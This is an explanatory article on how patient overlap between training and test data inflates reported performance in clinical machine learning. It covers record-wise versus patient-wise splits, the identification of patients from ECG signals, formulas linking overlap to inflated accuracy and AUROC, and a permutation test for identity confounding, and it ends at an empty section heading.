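# Patient overlap between training and test data in clinical machine learning, and how it inflates reported performance

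## Patients, recordings and what a test set measures

In clinical machine learning, patient overlap means that data from the same person are used both to develop a model and to test it. For example, a researcher who wants a model that detects heart failure from electrocardiograms (ECGs) might shuffle all the ECGs in a hospital archive, train the model on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. A patient with five ECGs in the archive could then have four in the training set and one in the test set. If the model labels the fifth ECG correctly, it may have detected signs of heart failure, but it may also have matched the trace to the same person's other four, whose diagnosis was in the training data. The score is the same either way, but only the ability to detect heart failure is useful for patients who are new to the hospital. The inflation is the reported score minus the score that the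 same method would get on entirely new patients.

### Why one patient supplies many examples

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard diagnostic version lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, each of which shows the same heartbeats from a different electrical angle. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a public archive of ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where staff routinely record an ECG when a patient comes to the emergency department or is admitted to a ward. They typically repeat it if the patient has chest pain or an abnormal rhythm, and may repeat it every day after a heart attack. The archive holds about 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients, or roughly five per patient.

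One of those patients, whom Gow and colleagues use as an example, has three traces, dated July 2110, 19 August 2113 and 25 August 2113. The curators shift all dates to protect privacy but keep the intervals between them, so the first two traces were taken about three years apart and the last two six days apart. Staff took the last one about seven hours after the patient's only hospital admission.

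The number of ECGs per patient varies widely. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG Demo*, which covers a small open sample of the Boston archive, lists 92 patients with between 1 and 52 ECGs each and a median of five. *ECG-ViEW II, a freely accessible electrocardiogram database* describes a South Korean teaching hospital's archive that averages only 2.1 ECGs per patient, yet 188,823 of its 461,178 patients have more than one, with a median gap of 340 days between recordings. Repeats are rarer in PTB-XL, a German collection that many ECG studies use. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, counts 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients, so 2,930 are repeats. Hospitals repeat ECGs when something seems wrong, so the patients with the most recordings are probably sicker than the rest. If so, overlap will be greatest among the cases that a diagnostic model has to find.

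Here, a recording means one measurement session of one patient. Researchers often cut a recording into segments, such as single heartbeats or 30-second windows, and treat each segment as a separate example. This increases the number of examples but not the number of people. The *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* of Moody and Mark (2005), a standard resource for heartbeat classification, contains 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Cutting these into beats gives about 110,000 labelled examples, more than 2,000 per recording. Researchers segment many signals besides ECGs. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses a public dataset of smartphone motion signals, with 10,299 windows of 2.56 seconds from 30 volunteers. The paper calls each window a "record", a word that other authors use for a whole recording.

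How much evidence do so many segments contain? Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an approximation for the number of independent observations to which a set of segments is equivalent:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of segments, m the average number per person, and ρ the correlation between segments from the same person. Their example has 600 short segments of EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) from 30 people, so m is 20. With ρ at 0.6, the divisor is 12.4, and the 600 segments provide about as much information as 48 independent observations. If segments from the same person were perfectly correlated, that figure would fall to 30, the number of people. Researchers seldom know ρ precisely, so Baygin and colleagues advise them to treat the number of people as the sample size whenever a claim concerns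 new people.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to make choices, such as which of two designs to use or when to stop training. The validation set is therefore development data, and a good score on it proves little, because the developers picked the model that did well there. They leave the test set untouched until the model is final.

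PTB-XL comes with a recommended division into ten parts, or folds, which keeps all recordings of a patient in the same fold. *BiMa-ECGSR* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct a full twelve-lead ECG from fewer leads, uses the usual split of folds 1 to 8 for training, fold 9 for validation and fold 10 for testing. It also tests on one American and one Chinese database. Testing on data from a hospital or source not used in development is called external validation, and is unrelated to the validation set.

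When data are scarce, a single fixed test set wastes some of them and makes the result depend on one split. Cross-validation avoids this by rotating which part of the data is held out. Altman, who looked for a rare abnormality of the heart's conduction in PTB-XL and a Chinese collection combined, trained on seven folds and predicted the eighth, repeating this until each of the eight had been left out once. Every recording in those folds therefore received a prediction from a model trained without it. Altman also set aside another fold and used it only once, at the end.

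Two measures of performance recur in this literature. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased cases that the model flags. If the model flags 68 of 100 patients with the disease, its sensitivity is 0.68. Sensitivity depends on the score threshold above which the model flags a case. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1. The model orders three of the four possible diseased-healthy pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75.

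Neither formula accounts for which patient a recording came from. A sensitivity of 0.68 is calculated the same way whether the test patients were absent from the training set or included in it, so a reader has to know how the researchers built the test set to tell which.

### Record-wise and patient-wise splits

A record-wise split divides recordings or segments at random, regardless of which patient they came from. A patient-wise split keeps all of a patient's data on the same side. Saeb and colleagues call the patient-wise split "subject-wise", while researchers who classify heartbeats call record-wise splits "intra-patient" and patient-wise splits "inter-patient". The table shows both splits applied to four imaginary patients with twelve recordings in total.

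| Patient | Record-wise: training | Record-wise: test | Patient-wise: training | Patient-wise: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five recordings) | A1, A2, A3, A4 | A5 | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 | – |
| B (two recordings) | B1, B2 | – | B1, B2 | – |
| C (three recordings) | C1, C3 | C2 | – | C1, C2, C3 |
| D (two recordings) | D2 | D1 | D1, D2 | – |

Each design uses nine recordings for training and three for testing. Under the record-wise split, all three test recordings come from people who also have a recording in the training set, whereas none do under the patient-wise split.

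The overlap in the table is realistic. If each recording is randomly assigned to the training set with probability 0.8, a test recording from a patient with five ECGs avoids overlap only if the other four are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so 99.8% of such test recordings have another recording from the same patient in the training set. The figure is 80% for a patient with two recordings and practically 100% for a half-hour recording cut into 2,000 heartbeats.

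When a patient has recordings in both the training and test sets, a model can score higher by using features that identify the patient instead of features of the disease, a problem called identity confounding. Even so, Wilimitis and Walsh note in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (2023) that researchers still debate whether to split data by patient or by recording, and that the answer depends partly on the intended use.

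### Three routes to the same patient on both sides

Patient overlap arises most directly when data are split by recording or segment. A brain scan yields many slices, much as a heart recording yields many beats, and one public collection of tumour images has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that every published split of that benchmark is by image rather than by patient. In one widely shared version, 95.5% of the 201 test images that the study could trace to a patient had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Keeping whole recordings together helps but doesn't always prevent overlap. Records 201 and 202 of the MIT-BIH database come from the same person, and Moody and Mark tell users to put both on the same side of the split.

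Two separate datasets can also share patients. A team may train on one, test on the other, and mistake the result for external validation. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two generations of a database of hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess, both contain the admissions from 2008 to 2012. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that users cannot match patients across the two, because the curators changed their method of disguising dates for MIMIC-IV and gave every patient a new number in the process. Johnson and colleagues therefore published a reduced MIMIC-III for use alongside the newer database. They kept the stays from 2001 to 2008, then removed the 6,636 people who also had a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV.

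Public ECG collections pose the same difficulty, and their curators provide less help with it. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) used the training data of an international ECG competition, which includes several databases with a common origin. PTB and PTB-XL, for example, come from one German institute. The competition files carry no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not look for repeated patients. They instead merged databases of common origin into single sources, which at least kept databases that might share patients on the same side of the split between training and test data.

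Pretraining can introduce patient overlap even when researchers split the data by patient at the testing stage. It is a first stage of training on a large archive, usually without diagnostic labels, and it produces an encoder, a network that turns a signal into a short list of numbers. Researchers then commonly freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input, for the diagnosis or prediction of interest. They do this because the probe needs far fewer labelled patients than a model trained from scratch.

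Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-ECG*, pretrained an encoder on the full Boston archive of 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients. The encoder reduces each ten-second ECG from 60,000 numbers (5,000 samples for each of twelve leads) to 128. Part of its training pushed it to give similar outputs for two ECGs taken from the same patient within 60 days of each other. Cavarra and colleagues then trained probes to predict death and heart failure after a heart attack. They split the patients correctly for this step, with about 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and no patient in more than one group. However, all the test patients were also in the pretraining archive, so the encoder had already adapted to their ECGs, although the probes had no access to their outcomes. Cavarra and colleagues disclose the 100% overlap and add tests on two cohorts from a different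 database.

The arrangement is common because few public archives are large enough for pretraining. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026), another pretrained ECG model, uses the same Boston recordings, as do several of the leading models it competes with. Testing any of these encoders on Boston patients is likely to include people from its pretraining data, however carefully the patients are split for the probe. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), an overview of errors in machine learning, lists overlap between pretraining and target data as a separate fault from a wrong split.

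### Patient overlap as a kind of leakage

All three routes are forms of leakage, in which information unavailable in real use reaches a model or its developers before testing. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields and sorted the errors into eight types. One type, "nonindependence between train and test samples", includes using the same people for training and testing. Others include feature selection on all the data, where developers use the test cases' answers to choose the model's inputs, and the use of future information, where a model learns from data that would not yet exist when it has to predict.

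A patient-wise split does not prevent these other errors. Baygin and colleagues built a dataset of 60 independent cases with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise, in which no patient appeared twice. When they selected features using all 60 cases before cross-validation, the measured accuracy was 93.3%. When they repeated the selection within each training portion, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about chance level.

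## How recognising a patient can replace recognising a disease

A model that matches a test recording to the same person's training recordings can repeat that person's label without having learned anything about the disease. Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease that uses only walking speed.

### A four-person example

Two of the four people in the example are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is measured ten times and always walks at the same speed. The healthy people are faster on average, but the slower healthy person walks more slowly than the faster patient.

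Under a patient-wise split, the training set contains none of the ten measurements from the person being classified. The training speeds nearest to the slow healthy walker's are 0.2 and 0.6, both from patients, so the model misclassifies this person. It also misclassifies the faster patient, whose speed lies between those of the two healthy people. Saeb and colleagues put the overall accuracy at roughly 50%, which is no better than chance.

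A record-wise split might hold back one of the slow healthy walker's ten measurements. The other nine are in the training set, all at 0.4 and all labelled healthy, and no patient walks at that speed, so the model gets the tenth right. The same happens with the other three people, and accuracy is 100%. The model has learned only four speeds and the diagnosis for each, which doesn't help it diagnose a fifth person who walks at 0.5.

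Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, found the same contrast in real data. They recorded 1,600 hand movements from 20 children with autism and 20 without, all reaching for a bottle. When they split the movements at random, their model told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy, even with only four children. When they tested the model on children who were not in the training set, accuracy was at chance with four or ten training children, 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. They then trained a classifier to identify the child instead of the diagnosis, and it was also 100% accurate. The 75% accuracy is better than chance, so the movements contain some information about autism. The 100% accuracy in telling the groups apart is not evidence of this, because a model that could only tell the children apart would have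 scored just as well.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes identity confounding as replacing the hard task of detecting the disease with the easier task of identifying the subject.

### ECG segments identify people

The walking-speed example works because each person's speed is constant and unique. An ECG is more complex and less stable, but it is close enough for the same problem to arise. In *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms*, Illarionov and Khudorozhkov (2018) used the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation database, which contains recordings of about ten hours each from 23 patients. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes, so many of the recordings contain both normal and abnormal stretches. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov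 cut the recordings into about 52,000 segments of 16 seconds, put a random 70% in the training set, and trained a neural network to detect the abnormal rhythm. Its F1 score on the test segments was 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

Near its output, the network condenses each segment to 40 numbers. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov then trained a second classifier to identify the patient from those numbers alone. It was right for 95% of the test segments, whereas guessing among the 23 patients would be right about 4% of the time. The 40 numbers therefore contained information that identified the patient, even though the network had been trained only to detect a rhythm.

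Segments of one continuous recording also share electrodes, device and background noise, so some of that 95% may reflect the recording session rather than the person's heart. When segments are split at random, either kind of match leads to the right label. The difference matters when the training and test segments come from separate recordings, because the model then has to match a person across sessions.

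Networks can also recognise patients from their ECGs, though less reliably. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, trained a network on ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to judge whether two ECGs came from the same person. It was right for 91.7% of pairs. It also picked out the matching ECG from 100 candidates in 79% of attempts, and from 20,000 candidates in 40%, where chance would give 0.005%. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, trained an identification network on ECGs from Trieste in Italy and tested it on 63,895 patients from the Boston archive, using only recordings at least 30 days apart. For 83% of the ECGs, the most similar other ECG came from the same patient. In a test with 14,521 of the patients, the success rate fell from 79% for ECGs a year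 apart to 64% for ECGs five years apart.

Both of those networks were built for identification, but encoders built for diagnosis also retain a good deal of the patient's identity, though less. *From Token to Rhythm* (2025) compared four pretrained ECG encoders on 608 pairs of PTB-XL recordings, without training them further to identify patients. The encoders ranked the patient's other recording first in 16% to 50% of cases, compared with about 0.2% for a random pick. Overlap between separate ECGs should therefore help a diagnostic model less than overlap between segments of one recording, but it probably still inflates test results.

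### Separating the person from the disease

Saeb and colleagues wrote the problem as an equation, which they used to generate artificial patients:

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

Here y is the value of one feature, such as walking speed, in one recording of one person. The four terms are:

- **aβ, the disease.** β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and a sets the strength of the effect.
- **bu, the person.** u is a random number for each person and feature, and it stays the same in all of that person's recordings. The larger b is, the more people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease.
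- **cv, the occasion.** v is a new random number for every recording, so c sets how much one person's recordings differ from each other.
- **dε, the feature.** ε is the same for everybody, so it does not help to distinguish anyone.

The first two terms are constant for any one person, so we can estimate the sum aβ + bu quite precisely from a patient's recordings, but not how much of it comes from the disease. A model has to compare many people to estimate the disease's share, because the personal offsets average out across a group and the disease effect does not. Under a record-wise split, the model can skip this comparison, since the sum is enough to recognise the person and assign the label it learned for them in training.

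The simulation used 4 to 32 people, half of them diseased, with 100 recordings per person and ten features per recording. Saeb and colleagues set a to 0.5, which puts healthy and diseased people one unit apart on each feature, and d to 0.1. They varied b and c between 0 and 2. With b at 1, the difference between two people's personal offsets has a standard deviation of 1.4, so it often exceeds the effect of the disease. For each setting, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half of the data and tested it on the other half. They measured the true error on ten newly generated people.

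When b and c were both small, the disease dominated and both kinds of split gave low errors. Raising b with only a few people in the data sharply increased the patient-wise error but barely changed the record-wise error. When c is zero, for example, all recordings of a person are identical, so under a record-wise split nearly every test recording has an exact copy in the training set, however large the personal differences are. With more people, the record-wise error also rose, but it stayed below the patient-wise error. The patient-wise estimate was close to the true error throughout, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. Real signals are messier than this equation, but the simulation has the advantage that the true error is known.

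### Early evidence from real data

Saeb and colleagues also tested both splits on the public smartphone data from 30 volunteers, where the task was to distinguish six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. Under the record-wise split, the error was about 2%, whether they used data from two people or all 30. Under the patient-wise split, the error was 27% with two people, one for training and one for testing. With all 30 people, it fell to 9% when half of them were in the training set and to about 7% when all but one were in it.

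Finally, they reviewed published studies that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes. Of the 62 papers that met their criteria, 28 used record-wise splits and 34 used patient-wise splits. They could extract error rates from 47 of the papers, and the median was 5.6% for the record-wise studies and 13.0% for the patient-wise ones. The two groups studied different tasks with different data, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The record-wise papers had a median of 9.0 citations and the patient-wise papers 10.5, so readers did not seem to penalise the weaker design. The review covers papers from 2010 onwards and is about a decade old, so it does not show how common record-wise splitting is today. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) challenged the recommendation to split by patient in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, arguing that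 it leaves an important problem unsolved.

A comparison within one dataset avoids the weakness of the review. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) made such a comparison for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, changing only whether each person's recordings were kept in the same cross-validation fold. The AUROC was 0.892 when a person's recordings could be split across folds and 0.693 when they were kept together. The difference of 0.200 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.330, so its size is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

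### How many test recordings are affected

How much overlap inflates a score depends partly on how many test recordings have a sibling in the training set, meaning another recording of the same patient. Suppose that each recording enters the training set with probability p, independently of the others, and take a test recording from a patient who has m recordings. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example of a patient with five ECGs, the other m − 1 recordings all miss the training set with probability (1 − p)^(m − 1), so the test recording has at least one sibling in training with probability

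1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1)

The share for the whole test set, q, is the average of this probability over all recordings. A patient with m recordings counts m times in that average, so calculating q exactly requires knowing how many recordings each patient has.

Papers often give only the number of recordings R and the number of patients P. For an 80/20 split, these are enough to set limits on q. The table compares what each patient adds to the average with m − 1, the patient's number of repeats.

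| Recordings of the patient (m) | Chance of a sibling in training | m × chance | Repeats (m − 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 2.88 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 4.99 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 10.00 | 9 | 1.11 |

The ratio is 1.6 for patients with two recordings and falls towards 1 as the number of recordings grows. Summed over all patients, the repeats come to R − P. The sum of the fourth column's counterpart, m × chance, must therefore lie between 1 and 1.6 times R − P, and dividing by R gives

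(R − P)/R ≤ q ≤ 1.6 (R − P)/R

where q also cannot exceed 1. The share is near the upper limit if most patients with repeats have exactly two recordings, and near the lower limit if a few patients account for most of the repeats.

In PTB-XL, 2,930 of the 21,799 recordings (13.4%) are repeat recordings of patients already in the dataset. With a random 80/20 split, between 13% and 22% of test recordings would have another recording from the same patient in the training set. For the Boston archive, which has 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients, the range would be 80% to 100%.

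### From overlap to inflation

Let A_seen be the model's accuracy on test recordings with a sibling in training, and A_unseen its accuracy on those without. The reported accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

reported accuracy = q · A_seen + (1 − q) · A_unseen

Subtracting A_unseen, the accuracy on new patients, leaves

inflation = q (A_seen − A_unseen)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right for 90% of recordings with a sibling and 80% of those without, a gap of ten points. A random split of PTB-XL would then inflate accuracy by 1.3 to 2.2 points, to about 82%. In the Boston archive, the same gap would add 8 to 10 points, so reported accuracy would be 88% to 90% for a model that achieves 80% on new patients. When researchers cut long recordings into thousands of segments, nearly every test segment has a sibling (q is practically 1), so the inflation is practically the whole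 gap.

The formula assumes that the two groups of recordings would be equally easy to classify without overlap. This may not hold in a hospital archive, where patients with many ECGs are probably sicker than those with one. Their disease could be more obvious, or other conditions could obscure it. Researchers can therefore measure the gap more reliably if they score the same test recordings twice, once with the siblings in the training set and once without, instead of only comparing the two groups within one test set.

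The formula also works for sensitivity when q is the share of diseased test recordings that have a sibling. If diseased patients have more repeat recordings than healthy ones, this share is higher than the share across all test recordings, and overlap can inflate sensitivity more than specificity.

### Why AUROC does not mix in the same way

Accuracy and sensitivity are averages over single recordings. The AUROC is an average over pairs, each with one diseased and one healthy recording, and in some pairs only one of the two has a sibling in training. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove that the AUROC of a mixed dataset is a weighted average over all combinations of groups, including the pairs that cross from one group to another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the version for two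 groups. If the share q is the same among diseased and healthy recordings, it becomes

AUROC = q² · A_both + (1 − q)² · A_neither + q(1 − q) · (A_diseased + A_healthy)

Each A is the proportion of pairs that the model ranks correctly. The subscripts show which recordings in the pair come from a patient who also has a recording in the training data: both, neither, only the diseased one or only the healthy one.

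Sudjianto and Liu give an example with six cases in two groups of three. The AUROC is 1 within one group and 0.5 within the other, which average 0.75. The AUROC for all six cases together is 0.889, because five of the nine pairs of a positive and a negative case cross between the groups, and the model happens to rank all five correctly.

Patient overlap can inflate AUROC more than accuracy. AUROC is computed over pairs of one diseased and one healthy recording, and overlap in either can affect the ranking. Suppose a model recognises every patient from its training data and gives them scores near 1 if they are diseased and near 0 if they are healthy, while new patients receive scores in between. It then ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two recordings comes from a patient in the training data. If this is true of a fifth of the test recordings (q = 0.2), errors are possible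 only in the 64% of pairs where both patients are new. If the AUROC among those pairs is 0.80, the total is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.872, whereas the formula for accuracy would have predicted 0.84. The inflation is thus 0.072 instead of 0.040. Real models recognise patients less perfectly, and pairs of one recognised and one new patient can even lower the AUROC if the two groups' scores are on different scales.

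### Fixed diagnoses and changing labels

Recognising a patient helps a model most when the patient has the same label in every recording, as with Parkinson's disease or autism. The model can then output the label it learned for that patient in training, so A_seen can reach 100% even if the signal contains no trace of the disease. In that case, A_unseen would be 50% in a balanced dataset, and inflation could be as high as 50 points.

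Other labels vary within a patient. A single ECG recording can contain both normal and abnormal heartbeats, and every volunteer in the smartphone data performed all six activities, so recognising a volunteer does not reveal the activity. Even so, the record-wise error in that experiment was about 2%, against 7% to 9% for people the model had not seen. This is probably because the training set included the same volunteer's own walking, sitting and stair climbing. The model could learn how one person walks, which is easier than learning how people walk in general. This helps if that person will keep using the system, but it does not carry over to anyone else.

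Many medical datasets fall between the two. Atrial fibrillation, for example, can come and go in the same patient. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov list the number of normal and abnormal segments for five of their 23 patients. One has 2,301 segments with atrial fibrillation and none without, another has 13 with and 2,282 without, and the other three are more mixed. A model that ignored the rhythm, recognised these five patients and always gave each one's more common label would be right for 81% of their segments, compared with 51% for a model that always gave the more common label overall.

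Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined the outputs of three pretrained EEG encoders on four datasets of brain recordings. For every encoder and dataset, differences between people accounted for at least 13 times as much of the variation in the outputs as they would in random numbers. The researchers then removed the part of the outputs that a linear rule could use to tell people apart. Where each person had recordings under both labels, such as at rest and during mental arithmetic, this improved the classification of new people by 6 to 12 percentage points in the main tests, because the personal differences had been interfering with it. The test was impossible where each person had only one label, as with Alzheimer's disease, because removing the differences between people would also remove the difference between sick and healthy.

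For the same reason, Lin and colleagues warn that a good patient-wise score does not show whether a model has learned a sign of the disease or stable personal traits that happen to go with the diagnosis in that group of patients. A patient-wise split prevents the model from recognising someone from the training data and repeating their label, but it cannot correct a small study in which, say, the patients differ from the healthy volunteers in some unrelated way.

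### Patients, recordings and model capacity

The gap between A_seen and A_unseen tends to shrink as the number of patients grows, partly because a person is harder to identify in a larger group. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used a permutation test to measure how well a model could score on smartphone voice recordings just by recognising the speakers. The typical AUROC was 0.95 with 22 people and fell as the number rose to 42 and then 240. The larger groups also included people with fewer recordings (at least 10 each, compared with at least 100 in the smallest group), so the number of people may not explain the whole decline.

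The other reason is that a model trained on more people gets better at the real task. This seems to explain most of the change in the smartphone activity data and in Cavallo and colleagues' study of autism. In both, the record-wise score barely changed as the number of people grew, while the patient-wise score rose towards it.

More recordings per patient have the opposite effect, because they raise q and give the model more examples to match a test recording against. Scagnetto varied the number of patients and the number of ECGs per patient in an archive from Atlanta. With two ECGs per patient, the network identified the right person in 75% of cases among 500 patients and 66% among 7,000. With seven ECGs per patient, it did so in 92% and 88% of cases. Identification was therefore easier among 7,000 patients with seven ECGs each than among 500 with two, so patients in a large archive can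 still be easy to identify if they return often.

The last factor is the model's capacity to memorise individual examples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) studied an extreme form of overlap by adding copies of test rows to the training data in up to 2,047 tabular datasets. Simple models such as logistic regression gained the least, and unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training example exactly, gained the most. The difference in inflation between these two was 0.011 AUROC at a 5% duplication rate and 0.064 at 30%. These figures do not transfer to patient overlap, because two ECGs of one patient are similar but not identical. The ordering of the models probably does transfer, because memorising a patient requires the same flexibility as memorising a row.

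Developers can also select for memorisation without meaning to. Cavallo and colleagues tested this by choosing settings for an autism-recognition model in two ways, then testing both versions on children who had played no part in development. Accuracy was 75% when they chose the settings with a patient-wise split, but 58%, not significantly better than chance, when they used a record-wise split. The overlap in the record-wise split had favoured settings that suited the children already in the data.

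## Measuring how much of a score comes from patient identity

If researchers know which patient each recording came from, they can test how well a model could score by recognising patients alone. In the most thorough test, they give each patient a false diagnosis at random and check whether the model can still predict it. They can also train the model to identify the patient, or compare its scores on patients with and without data in the training set.

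### Shuffling diagnoses between patients

Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed their permutation test for datasets in which each person has several recordings but only one diagnosis. The steps are:

1. Divide the recordings at random into a training half and a test half, regardless of patient.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between patients. All recordings of a patient receive the same new diagnosis, in both halves.
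3. Train the model from scratch on the training recordings with their new diagnoses.
4. Calculate the AUROC on the test recordings, using their new diagnoses as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, without changing the division of recordings.
6. Train and test the model once with the real diagnoses.

Signs of the disease don't help predict the shuffled diagnoses, but a patient's training and test recordings still share a label, so a model that recognises the patient can predict that label. If the shuffled scores centre well above 0.5, the model can exploit patient identity. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real score, and a small one means that the model also learned something about the disease.

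The paper illustrates this with eight patients, each with one recording in the training set and one in the test set. Patients 1 to 4 have the disease and patients 5 to 8 are healthy. In the first shuffle, patients 2 and 3 are relabelled "healthy", patients 5 and 8 are relabelled "diseased", and the other four keep their labels. A model that recognises all eight people gets every test recording right by repeating the label it learned for each person. A model that detects only the real disease finds no pattern and is right half the time, because half the patients in each group now have the wrong label.

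There are 70 ways to label four of the eight patients as diseased, and only 36 of them split the truly diseased patients evenly between the two labels. In another 32, three of the four diseased patients share a new label, so a model that detects only the disease could reach 75% accuracy, sometimes by learning that signs of disease mean "healthy". A strong disease signal alone can therefore lift the shuffled scores slightly above 0.5. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, an earlier and longer account of the test, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) simulated 20 people who differed only in whether they had the disease, and the median shuffled AUROC was 0.55. A median slightly above 0.5 in a small study is thus weak evidence that the model recognises individuals.

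### Results for Parkinson's disease and autism

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to three Parkinson's disease datasets, using a random forest. The first is a public set of voice measurements from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), with 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have the disease. The second, also from UCI, has 26 voice recordings from each of 40 people. The third comes from mPower, a study in which volunteers used their own phones to record their voices and perform a finger-tapping task. The shuffled scores centred far above 0.5 in all three datasets, but varied more in the UCI data, where the test sets are small.

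The clearest results come from 22 men in mPower, 11 with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, matched by age, who each supplied at least 100 recordings. For voice, the AUROC was 0.952 with the real diagnoses, and the median was 0.954 with shuffled ones. In 58% of the shuffles, the model predicted the shuffled diagnoses at least as well as the real ones. Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 different record-wise splits, and the p-value never fell below 0.05. Under a patient-wise split, the voice model did no better than chance.

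For tapping, the shuffled scores were again far above 0.5, but only 1.4% of them matched or beat the real score, so the model had learned some of the disease signal as well as the men's identities. The voice result may have differed because a voice recording also picks up background noise and the distance between mouth and phone, which may be typical of one person's home.

As with voice, the shuffled scores for tapping fell as the researchers added people, up to a total of 290. The disease signal in tapping also became easier to detect, including under patient-wise splits. These results help answer the objection that patient-wise scores are low only because models underfit small groups. Underfitting did contribute to the low patient-wise scores for tapping, but it cannot explain how a model predicts randomly assigned diagnoses.

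Cavallo and colleagues ran the same test on their hand-movement data from 40 children. A record-wise split had given 100% accuracy in identifying both autism and the individual child. With that split, all the accuracies with shuffled labels were above chance, and the real accuracy was not significantly higher (p = 0.170). When they repeated the test with a patient-wise split, the accuracies with shuffled labels centred on 50%, and the real accuracy of 75% was significantly higher (p = 0.01).

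The movements therefore do contain information about autism, but the record-wise version of the test did not detect it. When a model can score at or near 100% from patient identity alone, using the real diagnoses can raise the score little or not at all. A high p-value under a record-wise split means that the score is not evidence of disease detection, though the signal may still contain information about the disease.

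### Why the shuffled score does not equal the inflation

A shuffled AUROC can be significantly above 0.5 even when identity adds little to the real score, so a shuffled AUROC of 0.77 does not mean that identity contributed 0.27. Two simulations by Chaibub Neto and colleagues show this. Both have 20 people, 13 of them diseased, with 10 to 20 recordings each, and a person's recordings are equally similar in both. In the first, the disease has no effect on the signal. The record-wise AUROC is 0.80, the median shuffled AUROC is 0.77, and the patient-wise AUROC is 0.57. In the second, the disease has a strong effect. The shuffled AUROCs are again significantly above 0.5, but the record-wise and patient-wise AUROCs are nearly equal, at 0.97 and 0.95.

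The difference between the two splits is thus 0.23 in one case and 0.02 in the other, although people were equally distinctive in both. If the disease is easy to detect, recognising the patient adds little, because the model would have been right anyway. The shuffled score measures how well a model can do using identity alone. Measuring the inflation itself requires a score on patients the model has not seen.

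The test also does not deal with other confounders. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched the men by age because mPower's healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, and a model that tells young people from old would otherwise appear to detect the disease. The test can also require too much computation, since 1,000 shuffles mean training the model 1,000 times. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers a test that needs no retraining. It checks whether a trained model's predictions still depend on a confounder, such as age or head motion in a scanner, among people with the same true label. The result would be hard to interpret for patient identity, because even a sound model gives consistently higher scores to a severe case than to a mild one.

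### Patients whose labels change

The permutation test assumes that each patient has a single label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to labels that change, such as disease severity. They suggest that restricted permutations, which allow only some rearrangements of the labels, might be an alternative, but leave this to future work.

When a patient's label can change, comparing scores on seen and unseen patients is safer than giving each patient their most common label and then shuffling those labels. The shuffling test would exaggerate how much identity can help. In the atrial fibrillation example, repeating each recognised patient's usual label was right for 81% of segments, but it would be right for 100% if each patient had one fixed label. The test would also miss the benefit of learning what the disorder looks like in a particular person.

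### Shuffling recordings instead of patients

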